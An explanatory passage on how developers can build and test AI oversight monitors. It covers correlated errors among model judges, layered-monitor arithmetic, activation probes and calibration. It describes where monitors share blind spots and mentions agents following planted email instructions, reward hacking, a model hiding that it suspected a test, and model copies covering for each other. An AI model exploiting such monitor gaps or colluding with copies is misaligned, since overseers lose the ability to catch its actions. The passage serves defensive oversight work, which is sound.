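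Choosing a monitor from a different company than the agent's doesn't guarantee that it makes different mistakes. When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if the same company had made them, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. They also matched more often if both models were accurate overall, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

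This measure leaves out how often two models fail together. They could match on every shared error and yet rarely share one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers both, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would if they were equally accurate but their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. With unrelated mistakes, they would both be right on 64 questions and share a wrong answer on about one, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. If they are both right on 70 and share a wrong answer on 10, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.80 and CAPA is about 0.42. The full version uses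 the probability each model gives to every option, so it also counts near-agreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflected real differences in accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama had scored higher than Qwen2.5 7B on the multiple-choice version, 51% against 41%.

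Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but shared mistakes could produce it without any favouritism. As Kim and colleagues explain, a judge with no answer key accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Judges also marked down models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer it mistakes for a wrong one. A weak monitor might similarly raise false alarms about a stronger agent's good work.

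Models' mistakes also seem to become more alike as the models improve. Goel and colleagues found this trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Their evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests of older models, so it doesn't show how often today's monitors miss the same dangerous actions.

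### The arithmetic of layered monitors

Suppose monitors A and B each miss 10% of bad actions, and an alarm from either one is enough. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If B misses 60% of the actions that A misses, both miss 6%:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses}) = 0.10 \times 0.60 = 0.06$$

The 60% here is only an example. It measures something different from Kim and colleagues' 60%, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

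Studies more often report the correlation ρ between two models' errors. For two monitors with the same miss rate *m*, it gives:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of judges choosing the better of two answers on the RewardBench benchmark. It was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, almost the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges, but only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. If monitors with 10% miss rates had the same correlations, two frontier monitors from different companies would both miss 4.8% of bad actions, while a frontier monitor and an equally accurate open-weight one would both miss 1.6%. But open-weight monitors are often less accurate, which would reduce that advantage.

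Larger panels improve matters less than their size suggests. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The six frontier judges in that study had an average correlation of 0.44, so they were worth about 1.9 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families were worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges, and that the panel did not meaningfully beat its best member. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that interpret images were worth fewer than three independent ones, although errors were less correlated between families (0.53) than within them (0.67).

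*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared flaws, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. But the study puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3. Voting or averaging can cancel errors peculiar to one judge but, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, can't remove errors that all the judges share.

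A low correlation isn't enough to make a monitor useful, though. If B flagged actions at random half the time, it would miss half of what A missed, and together they would miss 5%, less than the 6% above. But B would raise an alarm on half of all harmless actions. Developers should therefore compare pairs of monitors at the same combined false-alarm rate.

The most direct test on monitors suggests that skill matters more than lineage (the group of models that share a monitor's original training). *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 open-weight monitors from nine lineages on code containing hidden backdoors. Among equally skilled monitors, panels that mixed lineages did not detect significantly more. On new data, no method of choosing a panel by the correlations between its monitors beat using the single best monitor. With only 22 monitors, those from the same lineage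 had seemed to agree significantly more often, but that result disappeared when Jha added two more. Because its results are so sensitive to the sample, the study can't rule out a modest benefit from mixing lineages, but it gives developers little reason to accept a worse monitor for variety.

If B instead sees only the actions that A has flagged, as when a cheap monitor screens everything and an expensive one confirms the alarms, a bad action escapes if either monitor misses it. The chain misses 19% of bad actions if the errors are independent and 14% if B misses 60% of what A misses, so shared errors lower the total miss rate. The cheap monitor needs a low threshold for flagging, because the expensive one never sees the actions it lets through.

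### Comparing the options

None of these studies tested all the main kinds of monitor on the same actions, so comparing the monitors requires combining evidence from different tasks.

| Monitor | Capability | Cost | Shared errors | Favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent's model in a fresh context | Same as the agent's | High, since it rereads the whole transcript | Probably the most | Avoids the effect of position, but may favour its own style |
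| Weaker trusted monitor | Lower, and varies widely | Low | Probably fewer | Possible if it belongs to the agent's family |
| Strong model from another company | Similar to the agent's | High, and transcripts leave the company | Still substantial | Less reason to favour the agent, but may favour AI text in general |
| Monitor that reads activations | Limited to what it can detect in them | Low for a simple probe | Misses errors that leave no internal sign | Little tested |

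The strongest evidence against using a copy of a model to monitor it comes from Pombal and colleagues' tests, where GPT-5 passed its own faulty code much more often than faulty code from unrelated models. A copy can still catch some errors, and Guo and colleagues found that attackers succeeded less often when a copy of the model checked its responses. The self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe avoids most of the extra processing that rereading requires, but it keeps the review in the original conversation. Copies might also knowingly cover for each other, a separate concern from the unintended biases and shared errors that researchers have measured.

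The main risk with a weaker trusted monitor is that it misses too much misbehaviour. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses, one with misbehaviour and one without. Miss rates among the open models ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less generally raised more false alarms. They also trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on 153,581 examples of known misbehaviour. It improved mainly on similar cases and not reliably on new kinds, so a small specialised monitor could do well in a developer's tests and then miss unfamiliar misbehaviour.

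A strong model from another company avoids much of this risk, but the RewardBench correlations suggest that it may be no more independent than a different model from the agent's own company. Using an outside model makes most sense when the agent's company has no other model of similar ability.

Changing what a monitor reads may make its errors more independent than changing who made it. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that monitors reading the same source tend to fail together, so developers should give them different evidence. For the inbox agent, one monitor could read the conversation while another reads only the proposed command and the source record for its address.

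Even a change of format can reduce shared errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn programming tasks into precise specifications, either twice in one formal language or once in each of two. On one benchmark, when both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 10.1% of the time with one language and 5.7% with two. On another, the rates were 25.2% and 21.9%. The improvement was modest, but it didn't require a different model.

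### Reading the agent's activations

An activation-based monitor looks for signs of misbehaviour in the agent's internal computations, so it doesn't depend on what the agent writes. Anthropic considers this increasingly urgent because more of a model's thinking may take place without appearing in its written reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

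The simplest such monitors are probes, which need little extra computation because they reuse numbers the agent has already computed. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat for a higher score, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be useful. Probes usually need labelled examples, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons can detect harmful text without them. These neurons generally did better than keyword searches but worse than trained classifiers.

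Other tools translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description that allows an accurate reconstruction must carry information about the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions. Both trained models also start as copies of the model under study, so the one that writes the descriptions could share some of that model's misunderstandings.

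According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even better translation may not help if the inbox agent sincerely takes the planted line for the manager's request, because its activations may then contain no sign of deception or cheating. A role probe might still show that the agent had read an email as a user's message. A developer therefore has to decide which internal signs to look for, and should use them alongside a monitor that checks the action against the manager's actual request.

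### Testing and calibrating the monitor

AISI notes that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work. A developer can't rely on published scores and needs to test the monitor it will use.

The monitor's prompt should leave out the name of the model that acted, because labels alone can change a monitor's scores, but it should keep the labels that show where instructions came from. If the agent's name appears too often in the transcript to remove easily, testers can replace it with randomly chosen names and compare the average score for each name. Any consistent difference must come from the names, since they were assigned to transcripts at random.

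Tests of a monitor should use the agent's live output, since stored examples from other models can hide both self-attribution bias and shared errors. Bad actions are rare, so testers can also run the agent in simulations designed to tempt it to misbehave, and have people label what it does. The monitor should see these cases in the same layout as in deployment. monika_j and Hobbhahn also want evaluators to check that monitors cover every setting in which a company uses its agents internally, because a good score in one setting is little evidence about what happens in a setting with no monitor.

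People need to review some actions that no monitor flagged. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bad actions, and monitors A and B share the errors described above.

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 860 | 40 |
| A misses | 40 | 60 |

The developer can't see the 60 in the last cell. A common way to estimate a hidden total is to multiply the number of bad actions each monitor caught and divide by the number both caught, which gives 900 × 900 / 860, or about 942. The monitors have caught 940 between them, so the developer would conclude that only about two bad actions had escaped. The method assumes that the monitors' errors are independent, so when they share errors, their close agreement makes them look far more thorough than they are.

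A random sample of unflagged actions avoids that assumption. If people check 3,000 and find nothing wrong, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged actions are bad. For an agent that takes a million actions a week, that could still mean hundreds of missed cases, so the simulations are necessary too.

Finally, developers should reset the threshold whenever the agent or the monitor changes. A new agent may make subtler mistakes, and a new monitor may give a 5 to actions its predecessor scored at 7. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge against known answers, because a judge's error rate depends on which model it is judging. A developer using two monitors also has to set their thresholds together. If each raises false alarms on 5% of harmless actions, and those errors are independent, people will have to review nearly 10%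 of harmless actions.
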